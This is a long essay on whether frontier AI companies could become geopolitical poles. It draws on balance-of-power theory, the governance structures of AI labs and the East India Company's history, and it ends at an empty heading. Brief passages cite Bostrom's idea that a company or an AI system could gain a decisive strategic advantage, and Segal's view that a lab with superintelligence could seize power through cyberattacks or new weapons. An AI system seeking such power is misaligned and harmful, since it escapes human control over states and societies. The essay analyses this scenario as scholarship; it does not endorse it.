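# Private Corporations as Holders of Decisive Strategic Technology

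## Polarity, decisive technology and who owns frontier AI

According to balance-of-power theory, states arm, ally or otherwise act to stop any one state from dominating the rest. The scholars who developed the theory focused on states because states had the armies, the fleets and later the nuclear weapons. In 2026 the most capable artificial intelligence systems belong to companies, which have shareholders, customers and their own rules about what the systems may do. How much this challenges the theory depends on how much power the technology provides and who can control it.

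### The balance of power and polarity

A state that fears a stronger one can build up its own strength or join with others. Britain did both before 1914. As Germany's industry and navy grew, Britain built more battleships and aligned itself with two old rivals by settling colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. Weak states sometimes side with the strongest power instead, which scholars call bandwagoning. The political scientist Stephen Walt amended balance-of-power theory in 1985, arguing that states react to the threat they perceive and not to strength alone. That would explain why Western Europe allied with the United States after 1945 and not against it.

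Polarity is the number of great powers, or poles, in the international system. A pole must be strong across all kinds of capability. Kenneth Waltz, whose 1979 book *Theory of International Politics* did most to define the concept, had only states in mind. Europe before 1914 was multipolar because Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary could each tip the outcome of a general war. The Cold War was bipolar, since the United States and the Soviet Union so outweighed their allies that each relied mainly on its own arsenal to deter the other. The Soviet collapse in 1991 left the United States as the only pole, making the system unipolar. No coalition of major states formed against the United States in the next decade, and theorists still argue about why.

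Writers now describe AI in terms of polarity too. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the AI world "currently bipolar", with the United States and China dominant. The evidence is a set of national totals. American developers produced forty notable models in 2024, Chinese developers fifteen and European ones three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15 percent. These figures are old by the standards of the field. More seriously, they count a model made by Anthropic or Google as American because the company is, whether or not the US government can decide what happens to it. Segal acknowledges this problem, describing the leading laboratories as "powerful geopolitical actors in their own right".

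### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". Under this definition, the holder could be a government, a company or an AI system.

An actor with a decisive advantage would matter more than an ordinary great power because others could not successfully balance against it. Germany in 1914 was the strongest state on the European continent, but a coalition could still defeat it. A decisive advantage is, by definition, one that everyone else combined is too weak to overcome. The outcome would then depend on what the holder wants and on any restraints it is still under. For a company, those restraints are its charter, its board and the law of its home state, where it is incorporated and has its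 main operations.

Bostrom argues that AI might produce such a lead if it passes from roughly human ability to something far beyond it in less time than separates the leading project from the runner-up. A project six months ahead would finish a six-week transition before the runner-up started, but in a ten-year transition the same lead would be worth little, and several projects would go through it side by side. The argument depends on AI systems speeding up the development of their successors, since otherwise nothing would make the transition short. It also depends on the lead surviving theft, imitation and the slow work of building things in the physical world, and critics have challenged these points most strongly.

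The closest historical case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It fell short of Bostrom's threshold, since the United States did not come to dominate the world. The country had few bombs in the early years, the Soviet army stood in the middle of Europe, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb within about four years. The American weapons also belonged to the government. Private contractors ran some of the plants that made the materials, but none of them could have sold a bomb or refused to let the president use one.

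Segal writes that private money has driven the development of AI, whereas public money drove the discoveries in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. The US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defense AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024. The comparison leaves out defense spending, so it overstates the gap, though hardly enough to change the conclusion. Segal reports that many leaders of AI laboratories think superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in every field) could arrive within three to five years, though other researchers doubt it. Segal thinks a laboratory that built superintelligence could launch cyberattacks, wield political influence or design new weapons to seize power. No company has a decisive strategic advantage at the end of 2026, but a technology can strongly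 affect the balance of power between states long before it becomes decisive, and from that point it matters who controls the company that holds it.

### Who owns and governs the frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. In most corporations the board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive, so whoever can remove the board has final authority over the firm. The main investors often lack this power, because founders of American technology companies commonly issue several classes of shares with different voting rights. An investor who owns a tenth of the company may have no vote.

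Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects alongside shareholders' financial interests. It listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes three special classes of stock that carry votes but no claim on profits. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. This class generally allows the trust to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Another is a single share that the seven co-founders own through their own company. It carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters. The third goes to other employees, who can vote with it only on certain limited matters. Zinner (2026) calculates in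 *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust fills four of the seven board seats and the general vote, which the founders can win alone, fills three.

The trust's power in a dispute is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. On that reading, the trust can check the founders only with the support of much of the staff. The trustees regard relations between states as part of their work. Their chair, Neil Buddy Shah, spoke of AI reshaping "the balance of power between nations" when Anthropic announced the appointment of the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a trustee.

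Anthropic's largest outside investors are the companies that supply its computing power. Amazon owns 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent, all in non-voting stock, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google's stake includes about $10 billion of stock from a $26 billion private sale, in which Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC also bought stock.

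These investors have other means of influence. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Cloud marketplaces, where customers buy Claude through an account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A supplier in that position could pressure the company without casting a vote. Zinner cautions that suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any of them has done so.

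**OpenAI**, the developer of ChatGPT, has a similar legal form but a different history. It started as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and converted it into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time. When the reorganization closed, the Foundation owned 26 percent of the Group, Microsoft owned about 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

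So no investor can dismiss OpenAI's board. The Foundation can, but it is less clear that it would, since all but one of its directors also sit on the Group's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the reorganization, notes that the exception is Zico Kolter, and that ten months after the reorganization OpenAI had not named the second Foundation-only director it had promised.

Kolter also chairs the Foundation's safety committee, through which the nonprofit does seem to have some control. The committee can halt the release of a model, and Kolter testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay. It has this power partly because the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated for it before they let the reorganization go ahead. They also secured a commitment that directors would consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, in decisions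 about safety and security. These arrangements may come up again soon, because OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive the listing.

**Google** has a simpler structure, as a wholly owned subsidiary of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) says that shareholders elect all directors every year and can remove them with or without cause. The co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can together decide those votes because they own most of a class of shares with ten votes each, which gives them 52.7 percent of the total, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. A proposal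 to give every share one vote won 31 percent of the votes in June 2026. The analysis estimates that it would have won about 96 percent without the ten-vote shares. BlackRock, an asset manager and the largest disclosed outside holder, had 2.5 percent of the votes.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired **xAI**, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and the holders of its ten-vote Class B shares elect a majority of the board, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk had 93.6 percent of those shares before the company's stock market listing, according to investingLive (2026). AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026), written on the eve of the listing in June, put his share of all votes afterwards at more than 82 percent.

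Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter in which the overseers of several investment funds concluded that Musk can lose these posts only by voting against himself. According to the letter, he also owned about 42 percent of the equity, which makes him the largest investor. Outside investors hold mainly Class A shares, which carry one vote each.

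The main Chinese developers are owned and controlled in different ways. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is a Cayman Islands company listed in New York and Hong Kong. A partnership of its senior managers can nominate a majority of the directors, subject to a shareholder vote. ByteDance is also a Cayman company, but unlisted. The chief executive of its subsidiary TikTok told the US Congress in 2023 that global institutional investors owned about 60 percent of ByteDance, and its founder and employees about 20 percent each. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of both, controlled both when DeepSeek's models became famous in early 2025. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, raised money that year from funds owned by several Chinese cities and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

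Share registers are a less reliable guide to who controls a company in China than in the United States. Investors in the Cayman companies often have only a contractual claim on the businesses inside China, so their votes may give them little control over those businesses. Segal writes that there is little question that the Communist Party is "in command", regardless of who elects the directors.

### Three questions for every case

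For more than four centuries, firms have held technology that mattered to states, under charters, patents, concessions and ordinary company law. Three questions help to compare these firms: who owned the technology, who could direct its use, and how fast could the home state take control?

Ownership is usually easier to establish than direction, which is the power to decide who may use the technology and for what. Owning part of a company does not necessarily bring that power, and Amazon's and Google's combined 28 percent of Anthropic does not give them command of it. Direction may belong to a founder whose shares carry ten votes each, a body of trustees, a large customer who writes conditions into a contract, or an engineer who can switch off a service. It sometimes passes from one party to another during a single war.

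The question about the home state is how quickly it can take control of the firm. Given enough time, a functioning state can nearly always control a firm on its own soil, because it writes the company law and has the courts and the police. If it can take control within days, foreign governments are right to count the firm's technology as part of that state's strength, and the usual count of poles needs little correction. But if it needs years, the firm's own choices may settle a war or a technological race in the meantime. If the technology gave the firm a decisive strategic advantage, the outcome would depend on whether the state could act before the firm had used its lead.

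## Whether a corporation can count as a great power

In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz listed the capabilities that make a state a great power: population and territory, natural resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. He thought it was a mistake to rank states on one capability at a time, because governments use wealth to build armies, which then protect that wealth. Japan had one of the world's largest economies in 1979, but it relied on the United States for defense, and Waltz did not count it as one of the two great powers.

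C. Raja Mohan sets a more detailed standard in *Foreign Affairs*. A pole must be able to project military power around the world, lead in technology and industry, anchor alliances, shape norms, provide public goods and absorb shocks. Influence in one or two fields is not enough. Both writers define a pole as a state (Mohan also allows for a bloc), which rules out companies. It is more useful to ask whether a company could ever meet their other requirements.

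Waltz faced a version of this question in the 1970s, when many scholars thought multinational companies were making states obsolete. He compared the international system to a market. Economists call a market an oligopoly when a few large firms dominate it, even if hundreds of small ones also trade there. Waltz likewise defined the international system by its major actors, though he granted that states had never been the only actors. He argued that scholars would need a theory that denied states the central role only if other actors came to the point of "rivaling or surpassing the great powers, not just a few of the minor ones", and he saw no sign of this.

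One reason was that governments can leave companies alone for decades and still rewrite the rules once they care enough. Another was that states last longer. Waltz asked which would still be around in a hundred years: the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and Uganda, or Ford, IBM, Shell, Unilever and the tractor maker Massey-Ferguson. He bet on the states, "perhaps even on Uganda". So far the difference in survival has been smaller than he expected. The Soviet Union broke up twelve years after he wrote, and four of the five companies are still trading.

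A broader count favors Waltz. In an essay for *Oligarchic sovereignty*, a forum by Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025), the political scientist Daniel Drezner notes that none of the ten most valuable companies of 1980 was still in the top ten in 2025, and only one from 2000 was. Eight of the ten largest economies of 1980 were still in the top ten, as were all ten from 2000. But share prices swing more than national output, and a company can leave the top ten without losing much of its power. A race to build a decisive technology might also last only a few years, in which case the winning company's ability to survive for a century would hardly matter.

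New technology alone does not meet Waltz's condition. In an essay on realism after the Cold War, Waltz (2000) distinguished changes of the system, which would make the old theory irrelevant, from changes within it. Waltz called nuclear weapons perhaps the greatest change within the system in history, but argued that states still had to look after their own security after nuclear weapons appeared. By this reasoning, the theory could still hold if AI transformed warfare, but it would be in doubt if AI made a non-state actor one of the main powers.

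### Companies as international actors

Nye and Keohane, whom Waltz was answering, had made a more modest claim than he sometimes implied. In *Transnational Relations and World Politics* (1971), they wrote that states are "by no means the only actors" and set out to study contacts across borders that foreign ministries do not control. They added lines to the usual diagram of relations between governments to show that a company can deal directly with a foreign government, or with people and companies in the foreign society, without going through its own government. They took an example from Arnold Wolfers, who had earlier named the Vatican and the Arabian-American Oil Company as organizations that could sometimes change the course of events.

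In their conclusion, Nye and Keohane disputed the older view's assumptions that only states matter and that each state acts as a unit. Their second objection is important for AI because if a ministry, a court and a company in the same country pursue different aims, other governments cannot predict the company's actions from its nationality.

However, Nye and Keohane thought international companies were still tied to their home countries. They called an organization "geocentric" only if its leadership and conduct showed no special tie to one or two states, and few met this standard. Among 150 multinationals based in the United States in the 1960s, 21 percent of employees were foreigners, but only 1.5 percent of managers were.

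The British political economist Susan Strange went further and broadened the definition of power. Most scholars had studied relational power, the ability to make someone do what they would otherwise not do. In *States and Markets* (1988), she added structural power, the ability to decide how things are done and so which choices others have. She traced it to control over security, production, credit and knowledge. An AI developer that decides which tasks its model will refuse has some structural power over a ministry that relies on the model, even if the two never negotiate. Frontier developers' structural power comes mostly from knowledge and very little from security, where states still hold nearly all of it.

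Strange also described how states and companies bargain. In *States, Firms and Diplomacy* (Strange, 1992), she urged scholars to study diplomacy between states and firms, and between firms, as well as between states. The idea came from her work with John Stopford. Their book, *Rival States, Rival Firms* (1991), calls the three together triangular diplomacy and draws on studies of Brazil, Malaysia and Kenya. A government that wants factories, jobs and exports has to offer something to companies that could go elsewhere. Firms now also sign some AI agreements alongside states.

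In Strange's view, companies are not necessarily rivals of their home states. Her earlier article, *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony* (1987), counted what American companies produced abroad as part of American power, because their executives answered to Washington more than to anyone else. A strong company can add to its home state's power while reducing that of a host state, a foreign state where it has assets or customers. *States versus Corporations* (Babic, Fichtner and Heemskerk, 2017) criticized scholars for mostly ignoring Strange's call to study firms, and proposed studying firms and states together as members of the same networks.

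### The technopolar argument

In 2021 Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, applied the concept of polarity to companies. In the Foreign Affairs essay *The Technopolar Moment*, he argued that a handful of technology companies had begun to rival states for geopolitical influence, and that people should think of the largest as similar to states. In a video, *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, he said he had never thought of oil companies or banks that way.

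The essay's leading example was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, when social media companies suspended Donald Trump's accounts and Amazon stopped hosting the network Parler. No government had ordered them to do so. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) later argued that companies had gained power relative to states because they control digital space, where people spend more and more of their lives, and supply much of the infrastructure that governments and economies run on. It predicted that the 21st-century balance of power might depend on competition between states and technology companies as much as on competition between the United States and China.

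Bremmer did not think the outcome settled. He sorted companies into globalists such as Apple, which want open markets everywhere; national champions, which align with a government; and techno-utopians such as Elon Musk, who hope to leave the state behind. Depending on which group prevailed, companies might take digital space from governments, governments might divide it between them, or a new order led by companies might replace the dominance of states altogether. He also conceded that the companies "face constraints on their power to act", in a passage quoted by The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*

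Drezner, in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*, replied that those constraints mattered most. The Chinese government had blocked the sale of TikTok to an American company, and an insider thought the government would rather see the firm shut down. The US government had restricted chip exports to China even though this hurt Apple and Intel. Musk had needed Saudi money to buy Twitter and had to follow European rules in running it. Reversing a Marxist phrase, Drezner wrote of the "structural dependence of capital on the state". He added that Keohane and Nye's work had prompted decades of research showing that powerful multinationals had not transformed world politics.

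Drezner wrote in late 2022, and some of his evidence is now weaker. He cited the collapse of Meta's share price as a sign that corporate power is fleeting, but the price had passed its old peak by early 2024. His examples of governments overriding companies remain more convincing because they do not depend on how well a company is doing.

World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won't Run the World* considers whether Washington and Beijing should worry less about each other and more about people like Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg. It notes that people often call corporations colossal relative to smaller countries. For Waltz, that is the wrong comparison, because a company could be more powerful than half the members of the United Nations and still be nowhere near a great power.

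*The Technopolar World* (Aiken, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study by Columbia University students for Bremmer's own consultancy, tests his argument and distinguishes three roles that companies play. A company is an object when states fight over it, as they do over the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. It is an arena when others use its services for political ends, as Russian operatives used Facebook during the 2016 US election. It is an actor only if it makes its own choice with the aim of affecting geopolitics. Many of the examples people give of technopolarity therefore do not show companies as actors.

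In one of the students' cases, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge ordered Musk's platform X to block certain accounts and appoint a local representative. X refused, the court blocked it in Brazil, and Musk gave in. The students concluded that companies can act in geopolitics "until governments decide otherwise" and that a technopolar world is unlikely. But Brazil is a large market, and X could not serve it from abroad once the court had blocked access. A small country that depends on a foreign company for a service it cannot replace would have less bargaining power.

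Bremmer (2025) revised the theory in *The Technopolar Paradox* but kept the term "technopolar". None of the three futures had arrived. In China, the state had taken complete control of the technology companies. In the United States, some technology company owners had stopped trying to escape the government and were trying to capture it, partly because AI, aerospace and energy projects need public support to grow. Musk spent nearly $300 million on the 2024 elections and then led the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut federal agencies and gained access to their data. Bremmer expected that most other countries would have to align with either a technopolar United States or a statist China.

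With this revision, Bremmer concedes more than he acknowledges. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, his summary for GZERO Media, he describes "two poles of concentrated power", the same two countries any conventional theorist would name. Even if a company's owner directs American foreign policy, other states still face American aircraft carriers and tariffs. They have to ask whose interests the United States is pursuing, but they don't have to count the company as a separate pole.

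Even that influence may be brief. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and was quarreling with Trump in public within days. Erin Lockwood, also writing in Atal and colleagues' forum, uses the episode to show the limits of power that rests on one person. Lockwood suggests treating such owners as individuals who shape world politics, much as scholars already treat presidents and generals. In the same forum, Maha Rafi Atal sees owners capturing the state, while Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler see the state enlisting companies in its rivalry with China. Apple, for example, tried to stay neutral and moved some production to India and Vietnam, but the Trump administration rebuked it for not moving production to the United States.

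### Importance, autonomy and rank

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three different claims as one: that companies are important actors, that they are autonomous, and that they are poles. A company is important if its choices change what states can do. It is autonomous if it can keep acting against its home state's wishes. It is a pole if it rivals the great powers across all kinds of capability. TSMC is important enough for several governments to compete over its factories, but this doesn't make it autonomous. Nor does autonomy make an actor a pole, as the example of Switzerland shows.

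There is ample evidence that companies are important. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 63 percent of the world's cloud computing market, according to Sarah Logan's essay in the forum, and Indonesia runs its whole immigration service on Amazon's cloud. Alina Utrata, writing in the same forum, argues that such companies have a new kind of power over governments because they can switch off a system without persuading anyone. The standard example is Musk's limits on Ukraine's use of his Starlink satellites. Utrata says a cloud company might threaten a government in the same way, but gives no case of one doing so.

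In Bremmer's example from January 2021, companies made a choice without orders, but US law left that choice to them, so the example is weak evidence of autonomy. Better evidence would come from cases where a company and its home state want incompatible things and neither gives way at once. Such conflicts are rare, partly because companies anticipate and avoid them, so we can infer little from a quiet period about who would win.

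The political scientist Swati Srivastava questions whether the line between public and private power is clear enough for a simple answer. In *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024), she and Justin Bullock expect governments to pursue sovereignty over AI, by regulating it, and sovereignty through AI, by using it to govern, police and fight, but do not expect companies to replace states. The governments' two aims can conflict. India says it must have its own "sovereign AI", and the American chip company Nvidia presents its products as the way for countries to get it. A government that buys these products gains capability but becomes more dependent on the company.

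Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, sort relations between states and companies into four modes, according to who acts and whether the other side gains or loses power. States strengthen companies with subsidies, lenient rules and preferential access to chips and energy, and weaken them with fines, antitrust suits and export controls. Companies strengthen states by supplying surveillance and military tools and by making the economy more productive. They weaken states by lobbying, moving to countries with laxer laws, and withholding information from regulators, as when OpenAI declined to disclose the size or training data of GPT-4.

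More than one mode can apply to the same company at once, so a single episode of cooperation or defiance proves little. But the scheme can make companies and states look more equal than they are. On Singh and Reuel's list, companies weaken states mostly by avoiding or delaying government decisions, while states can stop a company from operating, for example by cutting its access to electricity, computing power or foreign customers. Singh and Reuel also acknowledge that they often cannot tell whether a company means to weaken a state or does so by accident.

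### A frontier developer measured against Waltz's list

Only the claim that companies are poles would require a new theory, and Waltz's list can be used to test it on the frontier developers.

**Population and territory** is the easiest item to settle, because a developer has neither. Its employees, customers and users are citizens of states and can leave, and it cannot conscript or tax them. Its offices and data centers stand on land that a state polices. A great power that loses a city or a province can fight on from the rest of its territory, but a company has no territory of its own to retreat to if its home state closes its data centers.

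The most important resources for AI are chips, electricity, data and skilled people, and developers differ in how much of these they control. Google designs its own AI chips and owns many of the data centers that house them, while Anthropic buys computing from Google and Amazon. No developer controls the whole supply chain. Even Google relies on outside manufacturers for its chips, and the electricity comes from grids that governments regulate and sometimes own.

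**Economic capability** looks like the strongest argument for counting companies as great powers. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate, it would bring in $68 billion a year. The table compares that figure with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates of national military spending in 2024. Several European countries have raised their budgets since, so the comparison slightly overstates Anthropic's relative size.

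| Country | Military spending in 2024 | Anthropic's annualized revenue as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $997 billion | 7% |
| China | $314 billion | 22% |
| Russia | $149 billion | 46% |
| Germany | $88.5 billion | 77% |
| United Kingdom | $81.8 billion | 83% |
| Saudi Arabia | $80.3 billion | 85% |
| France | $64.7 billion | 105% |
| Ukraine | $64.7 billion | 105% |
| Japan | $55.3 billion | 123% |

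Anthropic, founded in 2021, takes in revenue at about the rate that France, a nuclear power, spends on defense. But it had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, so its sales left nothing over for an army. It could raise money from investors, but they would presumably want to know how it would be used.

Comparing revenue with gross domestic product (GDP) misleads in another way. GDP counts value added, which is what each business sells minus what it buys from others. If a miller sells flour to a baker for $1 and the baker sells the bread for $3, their revenues add up to $4, but they have added only $3 to GDP. Anthropic's revenue similarly includes money that it passes on to its computing suppliers. If these and other suppliers received 70 cents of every dollar, Anthropic's value added would be about $20 billion a year, the size of Jamaica's economy, rather than $68 billion,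 the size of Slovenia's.

Comparing a company's market value with a country's GDP is common but even worse. Aiken and colleagues, like Singh and Reuel, mention that technology companies are worth more than the GDP of many countries. But market value is the price investors put on all of a company's future profits, whereas GDP measures one year's output.

A state in danger can also demand a larger share of its economy. Ukraine spent about 34 percent of its GDP on its military in 2024. A company in danger can cut costs, borrow or raise prices, but its customers can refuse to pay and go to a competitor.

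Military spending does not translate directly into military strength, even for states. Saudi Arabia spent more than France in 2024, but France has nuclear-armed submarines and an arms industry built up over generations, while Saudi Arabia depends on foreign suppliers for most of its advanced weapons. A company would start further behind, because it would need government permission to buy heavy weapons, somewhere to keep them, and people willing to fight for it. The East India Company had all of these, with a large army and territory of its own, but it held them under a royal charter, and no frontier developer has anything comparable.

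Software is the developers' most likely route to coercive power. A company with the best system for finding flaws in computer networks might be able to damage a state without having an army. But to coerce that state, it would also have to make a credible threat and withstand the response. Its executives can be arrested, and a foreign government would probably hold the company's home state responsible for an attack from its soil, which would give the home state a strong reason to stop the company.

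Developers have a mixed record on **political stability and competence**. They decide quickly and understand their own systems better than regulators do, an advantage Bremmer considers decisive because any rules would soon be out of date. But they are less stable. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A developer's governing structure is also subject to laws it does not make. The attorneys general of two American states negotiated the terms of OpenAI's reorganization, whereas a great power does not need a foreign official's approval to change its form of government.

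A frontier developer in 2026 is therefore an important actor with considerable economic and technical strength, but it is not close to being a pole. This is clear under Waltz's standard, which judges a power on every capability on his list. The history of nuclear weapons supports that standard. North Korea, for example, has the bomb but is not a great power, because it is weak in nearly everything else.

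A decisive strategic advantage in AI would be an exception, because a company that had one could dominate states without first acquiring the population, territory and army of an ordinary great power. Until it had that advantage, though, the company would depend on its home state's electricity, courts and police, and the government would have time to act if it understood what the company was about to achieve.

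## The East India Company, 1600–1874

The East India Company came closer than any other company to meeting Waltz's standard for a great power. At its height it had territory, tens of millions of taxpayers and an army of about 200,000. It was a company-state, a trading company whose charter allowed it to wage war, make treaties and govern, all while paying dividends to shareholders in London. Parliament first regulated its rule in India in 1773 and did not end that rule until 1858.

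### Why rulers chartered companies

On December 31, 1600, Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants the sole right to English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. The political scientists Phillips and Sharman (2020) write in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* that European rulers wanted a share of this trade but lacked the money, ships and officials to fight for it. Rulers offered private investors a monopoly in return for taking the risk. Giving a private body powers of government did not seem strange, because towns, guilds and crusading orders had held such powers for centuries.

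A company-state had advantages over other merchants. It could use its own ships and soldiers to protect itself and attack its competitors, while unarmed traders had to buy protection from pirates and local rulers. It also had permanent capital, so it could wait for the price of pepper to recover after a fall that might cost merchants who had pooled their money for a single voyage everything.

The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, was at first more successful than the English company. In the 17th century it had the strongest navy between East Africa and the Americas, and it took Malacca, Ceylon and the Spice Islands from Portugal. The Portuguese king ran his Asian trade directly, through officials who served for three years and had no stake in the profits, and many of them diverted his income to themselves. The kings of France, Denmark and Portugal later founded companies but would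 not give up control of them, and investors stayed away. French nobles who owed fines could buy shares in the king's company instead of paying them.

The Dutch government set up its East India company partly as a weapon against Portugal and kept close ties with the company. The English company was at first more independent of its government, which makes it the better comparison for private firms today.

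### From a trading charter to an empire

The Company's powers grew from one charter to the next. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, uses the charters to date each new power. From 1600 the Company could make laws and punish offenders, as long as its laws did not contradict England's, and could wage war using the Crown's ships. In 1661 it gained the right to raise its own forces, choose their commanders, and make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. Later that decade Charles II gave the Company Bombay, part of his Portuguese wife's dowry, with full sovereignty over the port. From 1677 the Company could mint money.

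In 1683 the Company sued Thomas Sandys, a merchant who had planned a voyage to Asia without its license. The Company argued that it, and not the Crown, maintained the forts and diplomacy that made the trade possible. Sandys's side replied that this made the Company "a sort of republic for the management of trade". The Company won, but on the ground that the king alone had power over foreign trade, war and peace, so the ruling confirmed that the Company's powers came from him.

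In India the Company needed the permission of the Mughal emperors, who ruled more than 100 million people and had hundreds of thousands of cavalry. The directors told their agents to obtain Mughal grants in the name of the Company, not the English nation, so that the English government could not claim authority under the grants.

The Mughal empire weakened in the 18th century, leaving smaller powers that the Company could fight. In 1756 the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, attacked the Company's fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive recaptured the city for the Company in January 1757 and defeated Siraj ud-Daulah at Plassey in June. Money mattered as much as fighting to the outcome. Bengali bankers paid the Company more than £4 million to remove a ruler they disliked, according to *Original corporate raiders*, the Lowy Institute's review of historian William Dalrymple's 2019 book on the Company,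 *The Anarchy*. Dalrymple calls the battle a "palace coup".

The Company ruled at first through a new prince, Mir Jafar. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, whose forces it had beaten the year before, granted it the diwani, the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company could now use taxes to fund an army that could conquer more people to tax. In a 1769 speech that Srivastava quotes in a ProMarket article, Clive told Parliament that the Company had 20 million subjects, annual revenue of between five and six million pounds and 50,000 soldiers.

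By 1803 the Company's army had about 200,000 men, most of them Indian, and was roughly twice the size of Britain's standing army, according to Dalrymple's 2026 essay in DT Next, *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*. The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026) puts the army at 260,000 but gives no date. Dalrymple adds that by the end of the 18th century the Company spent around £8.5 million a year in Britain alone, about a quarter of the government's spending. The Company eventually ruled about a fifth of the world's population.

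### From delegated privilege to claimed right

To find out whether the Company's directors thought they held these powers on loan, Srivastava studied the records of all 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795, which the British Library had only recently allowed researchers to photograph. Because the words "sovereign" and "sovereignty" did not yet have settled meanings, Srivastava also tracked what the directors said about their "rights". Srivastava then counted how often the Company's sovereignty came up as an item of business between 1750 and 1775.

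It came up most often around peace agreements with the French and Dutch companies, after the grant of the diwani, and above all in 1773, when Parliament was debating the Company's future. Srivastava concludes that war "awakens sovereigns" because a company that has to negotiate peace must state its entitlements, and it comes to believe in them.

When the directors petitioned Parliament against a rival company in 1698, they defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but in 1772 they defended only their rights. Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal from 1772 to 1785, went further, arguing that the Company's rights over Benares, a territory it had acquired from an Indian ruler, came from Mughal law and custom, not from any British act. Edmund Burke, the member of Parliament who led the prosecution when Parliament tried Hastings, called such a claim "a monster that never existed except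 in the wild imagination of some theorist".

This is good evidence that the directors stopped describing their powers as a favor the state could withdraw, but weaker evidence that they thought themselves sovereign. Any corporation will talk about its rights when a legislature is about to take them away, which may be why the directors did so often in 1773. They also still appealed to "the Law of the Land", meaning England's. Hastings and Clive, who had both governed Bengal in person, made the bolder claims.

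### Governing by letter

A letter took about five months to reach India and the reply took another five, long enough for the Company's officers to start a war, win or lose it, and sign a treaty. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which the people giving orders cannot see what the people carrying them out are doing. The directors of the Hudson's Bay Company, which held a similar charter for much of what is now Canada, wrote to their agents that they could not judge affairs from so far away and must leave the management of the trade to the agents' discretion.

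Companies tried to make their agents want what the directors wanted. The East India Company let its employees buy its shares and trade on their own account. The Hudson's Bay Company paid bonuses, searched supply ships and opened private letters. These methods did not stop corruption, but Phillips and Sharman think they worked better than the methods governments used at the time.

They worked less well for war and diplomacy. In June 1782 the House of Commons called on the directors to remove Hastings for imprisoning the raja of Benares. The directors agreed in August, then changed their minds in October because Hastings was doing well in a war against the Marathas, the strongest Indian power. Hastings had heard about the dismissal and meant to resign. The following March he sent the directors an angry letter about their lack of support.

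Hastings could also get around an order by interpreting it narrowly. The directors had told him to keep out of disputes between the "Country Powers", meaning the Indian states, but in 1784 he intervened in one at Delhi. He argued that a country power had to have some permanence, and that the Mughal emperor's authority was more like a bubble. Any objection from the directors would have arrived long after the event.

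### How Parliament took control

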